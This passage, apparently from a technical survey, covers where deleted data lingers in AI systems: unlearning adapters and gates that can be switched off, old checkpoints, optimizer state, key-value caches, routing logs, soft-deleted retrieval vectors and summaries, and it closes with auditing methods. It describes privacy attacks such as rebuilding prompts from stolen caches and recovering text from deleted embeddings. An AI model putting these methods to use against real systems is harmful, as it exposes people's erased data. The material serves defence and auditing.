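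A developer should therefore recalculate the statistics and then test the model again, which took Shen and Li less than four minutes per checkpoint. But the images need the same cropping and resizing as in training. With the processing meant for testing, a model with nothing deleted lost 2.6 points of accuracy, compared with 0.1 points with the training processing. Shen and Li made this mistake in an early version of their audit, and it accounted for about half of the effect they first measured.

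Language models don't have running averages, because their normalization layers calculate statistics from each input. But a developer may fit another set of numbers when compressing any kind of model. Static quantization rounds activations to 8-bit integers, using a scale that can depend on the largest activation in a calibration sample, so a single deleted image could determine a scale. Shen and Li found that including deleted images changed 11% to 12% of the scales, but no accuracy score changed by more than 1.2 points in any of 118 checkpoints, 47 of which were vision transformers.

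### Blocking knowledge with an added part

Some recent methods for language models freeze all the original weights and train a small added part to block the unwanted knowledge. Removing that part restores the original model.

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, use low-rank adapters. Beside each frozen weight matrix W₀, they add the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

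The rank r is small, and α/r sets the adapter's strength. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r is 16, W₀ contains 16.8 million numbers and the adapter only 131,072. BLADE trains the adapters to make the model uncertain about each token of the forget set, and stops training on a token once the prediction is uncertain enough. On a benchmark for unlearning the Harry Potter books, the model's verbatim memorization score fell to zero. The training leaves W₀ unchanged, so anyone who can switch off the adapters gets back the original model, which has memorized the books.

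Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present this as a practical benefit because it "simplifies rollback, debugging and subsequent forget/retain requests". It helps a developer who wants to experiment with a safety filter, but when someone has asked for their data to be erased, it means the company still has a complete copy of what the model learned.

UUE, the method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), inserts a square matrix U after the feed-forward layers of selected blocks. U starts as the identity matrix, which has no effect. UUE then adjusts U to push the forget set's vectors towards the opposite of a vector that would make the original answer more likely, while limiting the effect on retained text. Wang, Liu and colleagues state that removing U restores the block's original computation. They also say that methods that leave the language model unchanged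 are insecure, because adversarial queries may still retrieve the knowledge. UUE has a similar weakness if the attacker can remove U.

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) adds gates to the last few blocks. For each token, a small network reads a block's output and multiplies selected values in it by numbers between 0 and 1. If a value is 3 and its gate is 0.02, the next block receives 0.06. On one benchmark, the gates averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on the forget set and 0.79 to 0.85 on the retain set.

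On a second benchmark, adversarial questions recovered forgotten facts with a recall of 0.052, compared with 0.250 for the best competing method. This shows that the method effectively suppresses the facts when people can only ask questions. But it leaves every original weight unchanged, and without the gates, the value of 3 passes through as before. Prenkaj and colleagues' conclusion that the knowledge is "gone, not merely harder to reach" therefore can't be right for the system as a whole.

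An attacker with a copy of the model could feed in different texts and see which ones close the gates, to help work out what the developer removed. The averages above don't show whether the gates could respond differently to a deleted document and a similar one that the developer never used. Mou, in a project at Stanford University, proposes a more general test of whether unlearning leaves artifacts that reveal the forget set.

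### Merged and detachable adapters

A developer can make an adapter harder to remove by merging it into the weights. If an entry of W₀ is 2.0 and the adapter contributes −1.5, the developer stores 0.5 and deletes both original numbers. Nobody can recover 2.0 from 0.5 alone. The developer can also merge UUE's matrix, by multiplying it with the last matrix of the feed-forward layer, but not the gates, because their values change from token to token.

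Merging doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. With r = 16, the merged matrix gives exactly the same output as W₀ for every input in a subspace of at least 4,080 of the 4,096 dimensions. Further training might restore the rest. If the original model is public, or the developer keeps an old checkpoint, an attacker doesn't need to undo the merge.

MoME reverses the design by putting the deleted data's influence in the removable part. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* for models that recognize the same person or vehicle across different cameras. During training, only retained images update the core weights, while the full dataset updates an added branch. Switching off the branch leaves a model whose weights never received a gradient from the deleted images.

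| Method | Added part | Can the developer merge it? | Model without the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | Low-rank adapters | Yes, by addition | Original model, with the forget data |
| UUE | Matrices after feed-forward layers | Yes, by multiplication | Original model, with the forget data |
| Causal Routing for Unlearning | Gates that depend on the input | No | Original model, with the forget data |
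| MoME | Branch trained on all the data | Yes, but this would restore the forget data's influence | Core model, trained on retained data |

In one test at a false-positive rate of 1%, a membership attack identified 78.4% of the deleted images in the original model, 1.2% in a retrained model and 1.0% in MoME's core. A serious restriction of the design is that the developer has to know before training which people's images to keep out of the core, and can't remove anyone else later by switching off the branch.

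Batch normalization can also weaken MoME's separation. Gradients from the forget set can't reach the core, but forget images still pass through the network when the branch trains, and they can change the running averages. Chen, Gao and colleagues say that developers should freeze the averages during this step, but they didn't do so in their tests on models with batch normalization throughout. Those tests were too noisy to show whether anything leaked.

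As with a FlexOlmo expert, switching off the branch doesn't delete it. After a deletion, Chen, Gao and colleagues would release only the core and let the company keep the branch, which can restore the removed capability.

### Comparing a model before and after deletion

An old checkpoint is dangerous even if the new model retains no trace of the deleted data, because the difference between the two models indicates what the developer deleted. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to measure this leak with membership inference.

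Suppose a model gives the correct label for Alice's record a probability of 0.9, and a model retrained without that record gives it 0.7. For Bob's record, which was never in the data, both models give 0.8. The drop for Alice suggests that the developer deleted her record, though neither probability would suggest this by itself. To recognize such changes, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained their own pairs of models on similar data, with and without particular records. They then trained a classifier on the two models' probabilities, or on the differences between them.

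The table compares this attack with an ordinary membership test that uses only the old model. In each case, the researchers deleted one record and retrained the model from scratch.

| Data and model | AUC, old model only | AUC, both models |
|---|---|---|
| Income records, decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |
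| Income records, small neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Handwritten digits, small neural network | 0.496 | 0.511 |

In the first two rows, the old model revealed nothing by itself, so the deletion created the leak. The last two rows show that removing one record barely changes some models. Each model was typically trained on only 5,000 records, which gives each record more influence than it would have in a large system.

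The attack was weaker against SISA, which trains separate models on shards of the data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used five shards and averaged the models' probabilities. Deleting a record changes only one of the five models, so if that model's probability falls by 0.2, the average falls by only 0.04. But averaging protects only the outputs, so someone with access to the company's storage could still compare the old and new versions of the affected shard's model directly.

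Deleting several records at once also helped, because it mixes their effects. For logistic regression on Insta-NY, the AUC fell from 0.972 for one deletion to 0.842 when 0.2% of the records were deleted together. Publishing only the predicted label reduced the AUC to at most 0.546, and training with differential privacy had a similar effect.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Brockschmidt and colleagues that found similar leaks when language models were updated or data was deleted. The more recent attack by Wu and colleagues on Phi-1.5 recovers the deleted text itself instead of only revealing that it was used.

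A company can reduce the risk by deleting every checkpoint saved after the record first entered training. If the record first appeared at step 3,400 and the company saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, it can keep the first three but must delete the rest. Some unlearning methods, including NPO and the KL method, need the original model for comparison while they run, so the company can delete it only afterwards. Deleting checkpoints doesn't stop an outsider who downloaded the old weights or saved the old model's answers.

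### Optimizer state and stored gradients

A checkpoint meant for resuming training usually also contains the optimizer's state. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

a ← 0.9a + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

With the Adam optimizer's usual settings, a deleted record's contribution to the running average of gradients shrinks by 10% at each later step, so only 0.5% is left after 50 steps. Its contribution to the running average of squared gradients fades more slowly, with 95% left after 50 steps and about 0.7% after 5,000. These figures measure how long a contribution lasts, not whether anyone could separate it from the gradients of all the other records. A developer who resumes training after unlearning can remove the record's contribution from both averages by resetting them to zero.

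A stored sum of gradients is easier to exploit. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) presents RELOAD, which can unlearn data that the developer no longer has. It needs the sum of the gradients over the whole training set, saved from the last step of training. If this sum is 0.8 for some weight, and the retained records' gradients at the same point in training add up to 0.5, then the deleted records contributed 0.3.

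The saved sum is useful for unlearning, but it is also a trace of the removed data. If only one record was deleted, the subtraction gives that record's gradient for every weight. In a linear model trained on squared error, this gradient is a multiple of the record's features, so it would reveal their proportions. With batch normalization, the subtraction is only approximate, because each record's gradient also depends on the other records in its batch. After RELOAD finishes, the developer has to delete the old sum or replace it with one calculated from the retained data.

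## Caches and retrieval indexes

Caches and retrieval indexes hold copies of prompts and documents, so exact deletion is more realistic for them than for weights, which hold what a model learned from its data. A developer can rebuild a cache or an index without the deleted text, which takes far less computing than retraining a model. Finding every copy is difficult because the system makes copies automatically, stores them as numbers that people can't read directly, and derives further data from them.

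### What a key-value cache stores

In each attention layer, a language model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process token i, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to and including i. It turns the results into weights wᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values:

oᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text gets longer, so the system can keep them in the key-value cache.

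Many systems also reuse a cache for later requests. If thousands of prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, the system needs to process those tokens only once. *CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that do this. When different users share a cache, the speed of a response can reveal what someone else typed. An attacker sends a guess, and an unusually fast reply suggests that another user's prompt contained the same text.

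*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who obtains the cache itself and has the model's weights can reconstruct the prompt. The paper's most widely applicable attack recovers one token at a time. The attacker runs their own copy of the model on each candidate for the next token and compares the resulting vectors with the stored ones. A close match identifies the right token, and the attacker moves on to the next position. A simpler attack adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to the stolen cache and lets the model answer.

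Luo and colleagues say that providers almost always leave these caches unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow every response. A cache therefore holds a usable copy of the prompt, so a company that deletes a conversation has to delete the cached copy too.

### How a name gets into the text after it

Because of attention, cutting a passage out of a cache leaves the later entries contaminated. Suppose a prompt begins "My name is Sato" and continues with a report. In the first layer, each token's key and value depend only on the token and its position, so the report's entries in that layer don't depend on the name.

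Attention then mixes the tokens' value vectors. Suppose one coordinate of the value vector is 5 for "Sato" and 1 for "report". If the attention weights for "report" are 0.2 on "Sato" and 0.8 on itself, its output is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. If a different name had a value of −5, the output would be −0.2. The model computes the second layer's key and value for "report" from a vector that includes this output, so those entries depend on the name. Each further layer can spread the influence to more tokens.

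*KV-Repurpose* tested whether a passage's cache can reveal a name that came before the passage. The original prompt put "My name is" and a surname before the passage. The researchers then reused the passage's cache in a new prompt that asked for the name without containing it. They tried 50 common American and 50 common Japanese surnames, three times each, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The model gave the right answer at least once for 35 of the 100 surnames. When they built the cache without the sentence about the name, no surname leaked, so lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation.

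The test made a leak more likely than it would be in ordinary use. The original prompt asked the model to recall the name, which may have encouraged it to carry the name forward. The scoring was also generous. It counted a surname after a single success, so a count of 35 could mean as few as 35 correct answers in 300 tries. But a company may reuse one cached document for thousands of requests, so even a rare leak would have many chances to occur.

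Suppose a company caches a product manual while answering a question from Alice. When she asks the company to delete her data, it erases her conversation but keeps the cached manual. Her name may still be recoverable from the cache, even though the manual's text contains no personal data.

*KV-Repurpose* avoids this by building the cache for each document in a separate request that contains no user's text. This takes an extra pass over the document the first time someone needs it. The model also processes each document without the others in its context. Scores stayed at 0.42 on questions about a single document, but fell from 0.61 to 0.40 on one set of questions that required combining several documents.

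### Removing a passage from a cache

To remove a passage exactly, the system keeps the cached entries before it and recomputes everything after it. In a 32,000-token prompt, removing tokens 1,001 to 1,100 means recomputing the 30,900 tokens that follow.

*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens if the system skips this step. The researchers gave models a list of facts followed by updates. In one example, the list says that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and an update then changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The researchers removed the old record of the creator in different ways and asked who had employed the creator according to the earlier records. The table shows how often the models gave the old answer across 600 such questions.

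| Model | Nothing removed | Old record hidden | Entries removed, later ones moved up | Text deleted, later entries recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 81.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 82.2% | 41.3% |

The last column is equivalent to a retrained reference. Its scores are well above zero partly because the old answer usually appears elsewhere in the text. For example, "Dark Horse Comics" remains in the text after the deletion, although nothing connects it to Abe Sapien any more. Hiding the record left scores 20 to 41 percentage points above this reference, which is direct evidence that the later entries had kept the connection. The advantage remained on questions that the models couldn't answer without the list, so knowledge from training doesn't explain it.

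Removing the old entries and moving the later ones up to close the gap, which is called compaction, made almost no difference. In another test, the researchers recomputed the later entries without moving them, and scores fell about as far as in the last column. The trace was therefore in the contents of the later entries. (Zhou and colleagues treat this as a useful feature, because they want a memory that can still answer questions about the past.)

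As a faster alternative to recomputation, *KVEraser* trains a small adapter to replace the deleted passage's cache entries with ones that offset the passage's influence on later text. As prompts grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, erasure time rose by 29.6%, while recomputation time rose 17.6-fold. On tasks like those used in training, the model behaved almost as if the passage had never been there. But the method suppresses the passage's influence rather than removing it, because the contaminated later entries stay unchanged. Someone with access to the cache could discard the replacements and look for the passage's influence in those entries.

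*Memory as a cache* (2026) describes a different memory design that could avoid the problem, because deleting a block leaves exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never encoded that block. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and its longest contexts, deleting a block and starting to generate took about 0.13 seconds, compared with 14 to 30 seconds when an ordinary transformer had to recompute its cache.

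### Recovering text from expert choices

The routing log of a mixture-of-experts model can be another copy of a prompt. In every layer, the model's routers choose a few experts for each token, and a company might log these choices to check whether some experts are overloaded. The log contains only expert numbers, but someone could use those numbers to identify the words in the prompt.

*Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) studies gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and chooses four of 32 experts in each. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so even one layer could in principle distinguish many tokens. The choices in different layers reveal some of the same information, but 24 layers still provide more than enough combinations to identify one token from a vocabulary of about 201,000.

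Nuriyev and Kulp ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text and trained decoders to predict the text from the router's choices. A simple decoder that used one token's choices at a time identified 63.1% of tokens. A decoder that used the choices for a sequence of 32 tokens identified 91.2%, because neighbouring words help to settle uncertain cases. It did not need the router's scores or weights.

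These results come from one model, with choices recorded in all 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't test how accuracy changes for much longer texts or whether a decoder trained on one model works on another. They found that random errors in the log reduce accuracy but don't prevent recovery.

Researchers advise handling a router's expert choices as carefully as the tokens themselves, which means giving routing logs the same retention rules as prompts. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days but keeps the routing logs for a year, most of the text may be recoverable from the logs throughout that year.

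### How a retrieval index finds documents

A retrieval index stores a vector for each document, called an embedding, which an embedding model computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. When someone asks a question, the system embeds it and looks up the documents with the nearest vectors.

Comparing the question with millions of vectors would be slow, so many databases use a graph called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). It links each vector to some of its near neighbours. A search starts at one vector, moves to a neighbour that is closer to the question, and repeats until no neighbour is closer. Extra layers with fewer vectors let the search cover long distances quickly.

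Deleting a vector is difficult because searches may pass through it to reach others. Suppose a search starts at A and can reach document C only through B. If the database removes B and its links, it may no longer find C.

*How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compares three approaches to deletion. Soft deletion (the paper's term is "logical deletion") hides B from the results but leaves it in the graph. Physical deletion removes B and its links. Rebuilding constructs a new graph from the remaining vectors. Soft deletion was the fastest, but searches became less accurate as deletions and insertions accumulated, which is a practical drawback even for a company that isn't worried about privacy. Accuracy after physical deletion fell and then levelled off, while rebuilding gave the best results.

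### Reading records marked as deleted

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested whether soft-deleted records are still readable. They stored 5,000 Wikipedia extracts in ChromaDB, a vector database, and deleted 500 through its normal interface. Searches no longer returned the deleted records, but all 500 vectors were still in the index file, essentially unchanged. In FAISS, a widely used search library, the type of HNSW index they tested has no delete function. They couldn't extract vectors from a third system, Weaviate, but its files grew after the deletion, which suggests but doesn't prove that the vectors were still there.

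The researchers then used Vec2Text, a model that generates a text, embeds it and revises it to bring its vector closer to the target. It recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from 98 deleted biographies of living people. It also recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses from 1,000 invented patient records, but no dates of birth or record numbers. Random vectors never produced the right surname in 200 attempts, so the names came from the stored vectors.

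Most of the wording was lost. The Wikipedia extracts scored 0.207 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the original text and is 1 for identical texts. The researchers compare this with 0 for encrypted vectors. That baseline is too low, because in another experiment Vec2Text produced generic text that scored 0.073 even after they added so much noise that the vectors no longer resembled the originals. On real intensive-care notes, the scores were below 0.01. Training the model on medical text and improving its search raised the score to 0.232, though only on a selected set of notes.

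Faces were much easier to identify. A classifier matched 99% of deleted face embeddings to the right person, but it had other photographs of the same people for comparison.

All these attacks require the raw index files, which an employee or someone with a stolen backup might have. A person who can only send searches can't read the deleted vectors, but the search process still uses them. In *Beyond Output Filtering*, Culatana and Li (2026) marked 70% of the vectors in a FAISS index as deleted. FAISS calculated exactly as many distances as it did with no filter, and all 100 searches they examined scored at least one deleted vector.

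Deleted vectors can also affect other users' search results. When Culatana and Li deleted 90% of the vectors, concentrated in particular regions, FAISS's filter missed many of the nearest live vectors. A search that skipped deleted vectors and repaired the broken links found 42.2 percentage points more of them, and a full rebuild found even more, at least 97%. When they deleted vectors at random, the filter worked about as well as the repaired search, so the effect depends on which vectors the company deletes.

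### Changed search results after a deletion

Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ghost Echoes* that a deleted record leaves a trace in its neighbourhood that people can detect with searches alone. They stored 500 invented personal records and chose searches whose top result was a particular record. They averaged the embeddings of the top five results before and after deleting that record, and measured how far the average moved. It typically moved 0.1522, compared with 0.0412 when they instead deleted a similar record from outside the top five.

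A change in the average of the returned vectors doesn't show that a trace survived, because a perfect deletion would also change it. In the paper's small example, a search returns three vectors. Deleting (0.9, 0.2) brings in (0.5, 0.6), and the average moves by 0.19. An exact search would have returned the same three vectors if the database had never contained the deleted one, so the whole movement is what a correct deletion should produce.

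A rebuilding test supports this reading. Mukkuzhi and colleagues built a new index without the deleted record, and the distance was still 0.1522. They conclude that rebuilding can't restore the index that would have existed without the record. But an index built only from the remaining records is that index, apart from random variation in how the software builds the graph.

They also report that restoring the old links around a deleted record cut the distance to 0.0012, which is hard to reconcile with their measure. The record was the top result before the deletion and absent afterwards, so the average has to change unless an almost identical record replaces it.

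The experiments show that someone who runs searches before and after a deletion can often notice the change. With five searches, the detection rate was 61.1%. This leak resembles the one from comparing a model with its old checkpoint, and the attacker must have saved the earlier results.

To find a trace in the graph, a researcher could build one index that once contained the record and another that never did, then run the same searches on both. They would have to repeat this several times to measure the random variation between graphs.

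### Summaries and neighbouring facts

After a company erases a record from its index, other entries may still contain the same information. Some exist only because of the deleted record. For example, an assistant with long-term memory may save a user's messages and also write summaries of them.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, hid random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in chat histories. They then deleted the original messages and asked the assistant for the codes. With one model, Gemma 3 12B, the codes were still recoverable from summaries of the chats in 21% of cases, the same as with no deletion. Deleting the summaries, blacking out the codes in them or rewriting them from the cleaned messages reduced this to zero. The deletion test used only 50 chat histories and counted only exact copies of a code, so it couldn't show whether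 a summary still described deleted information, such as an illness, in different words.

Other entries would exist even if the company had never stored the deleted one. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) studied a model trained to look up facts in a database instead of memorizing them. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United States – Capital – Washington, D.C." The researchers deleted a fact along with entries that stated it under other names, then asked the model about it with the database switched on and off.

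With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of 12,228 tests. With it on, the share depended on what else the database contained:

| Database | Deleted facts the model still answered |
|---|---|
| Original database released with the model | 0.7% |
| Small database with one entry per fact | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | 6.2% |
| Similar facts with different answers added | 7.2% |
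| Other facts with the same answer added | 13.6% |

In the last database, the search could find "Government of United States – Seat of Government – Washington, D.C." and return the deleted answer. The model had answered only about 33% of questions correctly before the deletion, so 13.6% is a large share of its original accuracy. The system's settings probably contributed to this result, because it returned the closest entry even when no entry was a good match. The experiment used only one small model, with 382 million parameters.

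Whether these answers count as a failure depends on the request. If someone asked the company to delete one database entry, the answer isn't a trace of that entry, because a system that had never contained it would still find the entry about the seat of government. If someone asked the company to make the system unable to state the fact, the deletion failed, and the company would have to search for other entries that imply the same answer.

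### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Deletes every entry after a fixed time | The copy, until the deadline |
| Per-user isolation | Keeps one user's text out of other users' caches | The user's own entries |
| Compaction | Removes the deleted entries and closes the gaps | Influence on later cache entries, or on links in an index |
| Rebuilding | Recomputes the cache or index from the remaining text | Backups, and other entries with the same information |
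| Encryption with key destruction | Makes the encrypted copies unreadable | Unencrypted copies, leftover keys and links in an index |

Expiry is useful for key-value caches because the company doesn't have to work out which entries a deleted text influenced. But the time limit has to start when the system creates the entry. *KV-Repurpose*, like many caches, instead removes the entries that have gone unused the longest, so a popular document's entries could stay for as long as people keep asking about it.

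Isolation makes deletion simpler, because the company can erase everything in one user's cache, but it also slows the system down. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, Wu and colleagues found that the first word of the response could take up to 14 times as long without sharing. Their compromise, CachePrune, uses a detector to mark sensitive tokens and shares only the entries for other tokens. This cut the wait for the first word by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with no sharing.

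CachePrune stops other users from testing guesses about a name that the detector has marked. But the shared entries may come after the name, as they did in the test with 100 surnames, and so may still leak information about it. CachePrune favours segments whose tokens attend mostly to each other, which should reduce this leak. Wu and colleagues considered attackers who detect whether the system reused a cache, so their privacy guarantee doesn't cover a name that the model itself repeats.

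For a retrieval index, Chakraborttii and colleagues recommend encrypting a user's deleted vectors and destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, while rebuilding the index took 2.25 seconds. Vec2Text then recovered nothing from the encrypted vectors. These vectors stay in the graph as meaningless numbers, which lowered search accuracy to 90.4% in their test, so the company running the index should still remove them later.

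The researchers' comparison of encryption with rebuilding the index is unfair to rebuilding. It lists personal information as still recoverable after a rebuild because an attacker may have copied the old index first. But an attacker who copied the vectors before they were encrypted could read them just as easily, as the researchers acknowledge elsewhere. To protect backups with encryption, a company would have to encrypt each user's vectors before making the backup and store the keys separately.

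Destroying a key also takes care. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common database, can leave the key readable on disk. Their system produces a signed certificate for each deletion. The signature covers only the user's ID, the key numbers and the time, so it proves that the company recorded a deletion but not that it destroyed every copy of the key.

Key destruction is harder to apply to key-value caches. KV-Cloak, a defense proposed by Luo and colleagues, scrambles a cache with secret matrices and usually adds less than 1% to response times. It builds part of the secret into the model's weights, which all users share, so a company couldn't destroy that part for just one person. Deleting the affected entries is simpler, since the system can recompute them from the remaining text.

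The order of these steps also matters. If a company clears its caches before it removes a document from the index, the system may retrieve the document for the next question and cache it again.

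## Auditing the removal of data

Auditors first have to find the traces that deleted data left behind. They list every component the data could have reached, compare each one with what it would have been without the data, and then test the system as a whole. Once a developer knows that a cache or an average contains a trace, clearing the cache or refitting the average is easy.

### Taking an inventory

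The inventory follows the data's lineage, in Cao and Yang's sense. For each component, the auditor asks three questions:

1. Did the developer fit it to the forget set?
2. Does it store a copy of the forget set, in any form?
3. Did the developer or the system derive anything else from it?

Answers to the third question add items to the list, and the auditor asks the same questions about those. The inventory is complete when nothing new appears. Here are plausible answers for the forum thread with the unusual username:

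| Component | Fitted to the thread? | Stores a copy? | What else came from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text database | No | Yes | Tokenizer, language model, search index |
| Tokenizer | Yes, if its training sample included the thread | Only the username | Every model that uses this vocabulary |
| Language model, with its routers | Yes | Possibly, if it memorized passages | Checkpoints, student models, chat model |
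| Reward model | Only if raters compared answers that drew on the thread | Unlikely | Chat model |
| Search index | No | Yes, as text and vectors | Cached prompts, summaries |
| Key-value cache | No | Yes, as keys and values | Later entries in the same cache |

A claim that the data never reached a component needs a supporting record, such as a list of the documents in the tokenizer's training sample. Without one, the auditor should assume that it did. The inventory should also include choices that the developer based on the data, such as which features to use or which public documents to keep, because those choices can preserve a trace of the data after every copy is deleted.

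### Choosing a reference and a test

The reference for each component is the same component rebuilt from the retain set, using only inputs that were not influenced by the removed data. If a developer rebuilds a reward model from a language model that was trained on the removed data, the reference may contain the trace that the auditor is looking for.

Many references take little computing to build. A developer who can rebuild an average, a cache or a search index can replace the old one without testing it. Tests matter most for the main weights, the router, the tokenizer and the reward model, which take a lot of computing to replace.

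| Component | Source of the trace | Test | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Strings that the forget set made frequent | Compare its vocabulary with tokenizers built with and without the forget set | Build a new tokenizer, then retrain or adapt the model | Mostly indirect |
| Router | Training on the forget set, or unlearning that redirects its text | Restore the original expert choices; compare routing with several retrained copies | Retrain the router and the model together | Direct for knowledge in experts that the router stopped selecting; indirect for the router's own parameters |
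| Removable expert | Training on one owner's data | Try to extract the owner's documents after removal | Delete the expert and its router row, and redo any joint tuning | Exact by design; direct tests are weak |
| Aggregator | Weights fitted to deleted records, or to models that learned from them | Refit the weights and compare | Refit after every deletion | Arithmetic; direct tests cover only whole systems |
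| Reward model | People's choices between responses | Compare its predictions with those of models trained without that person | Retrain it, then repeat reinforcement learning from the original starting model | Indirect |
| Normalization statistics | Averages over training batches | Recalculate them from retained data and test again | Recalculate | Direct, with almost no effect on accuracy |
| Adapters and gates | Unchanged weights underneath | Switch off the added part | Remove the data from the weights underneath | Follows from the design |
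| Old checkpoints | Weights saved after the data entered training | Compare the old and new models' outputs | Delete the checkpoints | Direct |
| Optimizer state and stored gradients | Running averages and sums | Subtract the retained records' gradients | Reset or recalculate | Arithmetic |
| Key-value cache | Attention, which carries deleted text into later entries | Ask for the deleted text while reusing the cache | Recompute everything after the deleted text | Direct |
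| Routing logs | Expert choices for each token | Train a decoder to recover the text | Delete them with the prompts | Indirect |
| Retrieval index | Vectors that a soft delete only hides | Read the raw files | Rebuild | Direct |
| Summaries | Text written from deleted messages | Search for the deleted facts | Delete or rewrite | Direct |
| Data filter | The deleted record's effect on which data passed | Run the filter again and compare | Retrain on the new selection | Indirect |

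### Testing the assembled system

Components that each pass an audit separately can still reveal removed data when combined. Suppose a clinic encrypts Alice's test result, which is either 0 or 1. It flips a coin, records the outcome in a key file, and records in its index whether the outcome matches her result. Each file alone is equivalent to a fair coin flip, so an auditor who inspects only one learns nothing about Alice, but anyone with both files can work out her result.

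Small leaks from separate components also add up. If ten components use independent randomness and each meets the usual guarantee with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the ten together are guaranteed to meet it only with ε = 1. The bound on how much deletion can change the probability of any outcome grows from a factor of about 1.1 to about 2.7.

The auditor should put the same questions to the deployed system and to a reference system assembled from rebuilt components, with retrieval on and off and with the caches empty and full. The auditor should repeat the test after the next scheduled re-indexing, backup restoration or round of reinforcement learning, since any of these can bring deleted data back.

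### The reference gate

A membership test can also give the wrong result when the data has been perfectly deleted. Gulati and Wunder (2026) guard against this in *Deletion You Can Check* by running the test on a retrained model before using it to judge any unlearning method. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 records at a time and then tried to remove 200 of them.

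They distinguish three levels of access:

- With the released model, an auditor can measure only its outputs or its loss on each record.
- With two checkpoints, the auditor can also measure how the loss changed between the old model and the new one.
- With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect parameters and gradients.

An ordinary user has the first level of access, while a regulator might have the second or third. Two-checkpoint access requires the company to keep the old model until the audit ends, even though that model is itself a trace of the removed data.

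Gulati and Wunder's membership score is the model's loss on a record divided by its loss on the same record before fine-tuning. If a deletion worked, this score shouldn't separate the deleted records from similar records that the model never trained on. The reference gate accepts the test only if a model retrained without the deleted records has an average AUC between 0.45 and 0.55.

On ArxivMIA, a collection of research abstracts, the retrained models had AUCs of 0.474 and 0.473, so the test passed the gate. On BookMIA, a collection of book excerpts, their AUCs were 0.122 and 0.257. An AUC of 0.122 separates two groups as well as one of 0.878 does, so the test would have rejected a deletion that was correct by construction.

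The comparison records caused the problem, at least for Qwen. They came from different books than the forget set, and the model had just trained on 800 other records from the forget set's pool. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison records with unused records from that pool, Qwen's AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They tried this repair only on Qwen, and only after seeing the failure.

A reference gate would be just as useful for other components. Mukkuzhi and colleagues' test of search results would have failed such a gate, because a rebuilt index scored the same as an index that might still contain a trace of the removed data.

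### Calibration controls and four checks

Models also change for reasons unrelated to deletion. To measure these changes, Gulati and Wunder express the change in loss on the forget set as a share of the change that retraining produces:

shift = (new loss − old loss) ÷ (retrained loss − old loss).

A shift of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the loss changed as much as it does with retraining. They then calculated the shift for several control models:

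| Control | Forget set removed? | Shift on ArxivMIA | Shift on BookMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, new random seed | No | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Routine update with 200 new records | No | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Retrained without the forget set | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Retrained, then updated | Yes | 0.911 | 0.947 |

An auditor who saw a shift of 0.132 might take it for a partial deletion, although the developer had only added new records.

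A candidate model then has to pass four checks:

1. Its membership AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.
2. Its shift on the forget set is at least 0.5, while its loss on the retain set changes by no more than 20% of the change that retraining causes on the forget set.
3. Its perplexity rises by at most 10% on both retained and held-out text.
4. The unlearning run finishes without numerical failure.

Suppose the old model has a loss of 2.0 on both the forget and retain sets, and retraining raises the forget loss to 2.4. A candidate with a forget loss of 2.3 and a retain loss of 2.05 has shifts of 0.75 and 0.125, respectively. Its perplexity on retained text is multiplied by e^0.05, a rise of about 5%. The candidate passes the second check and the retained-text half of the third.

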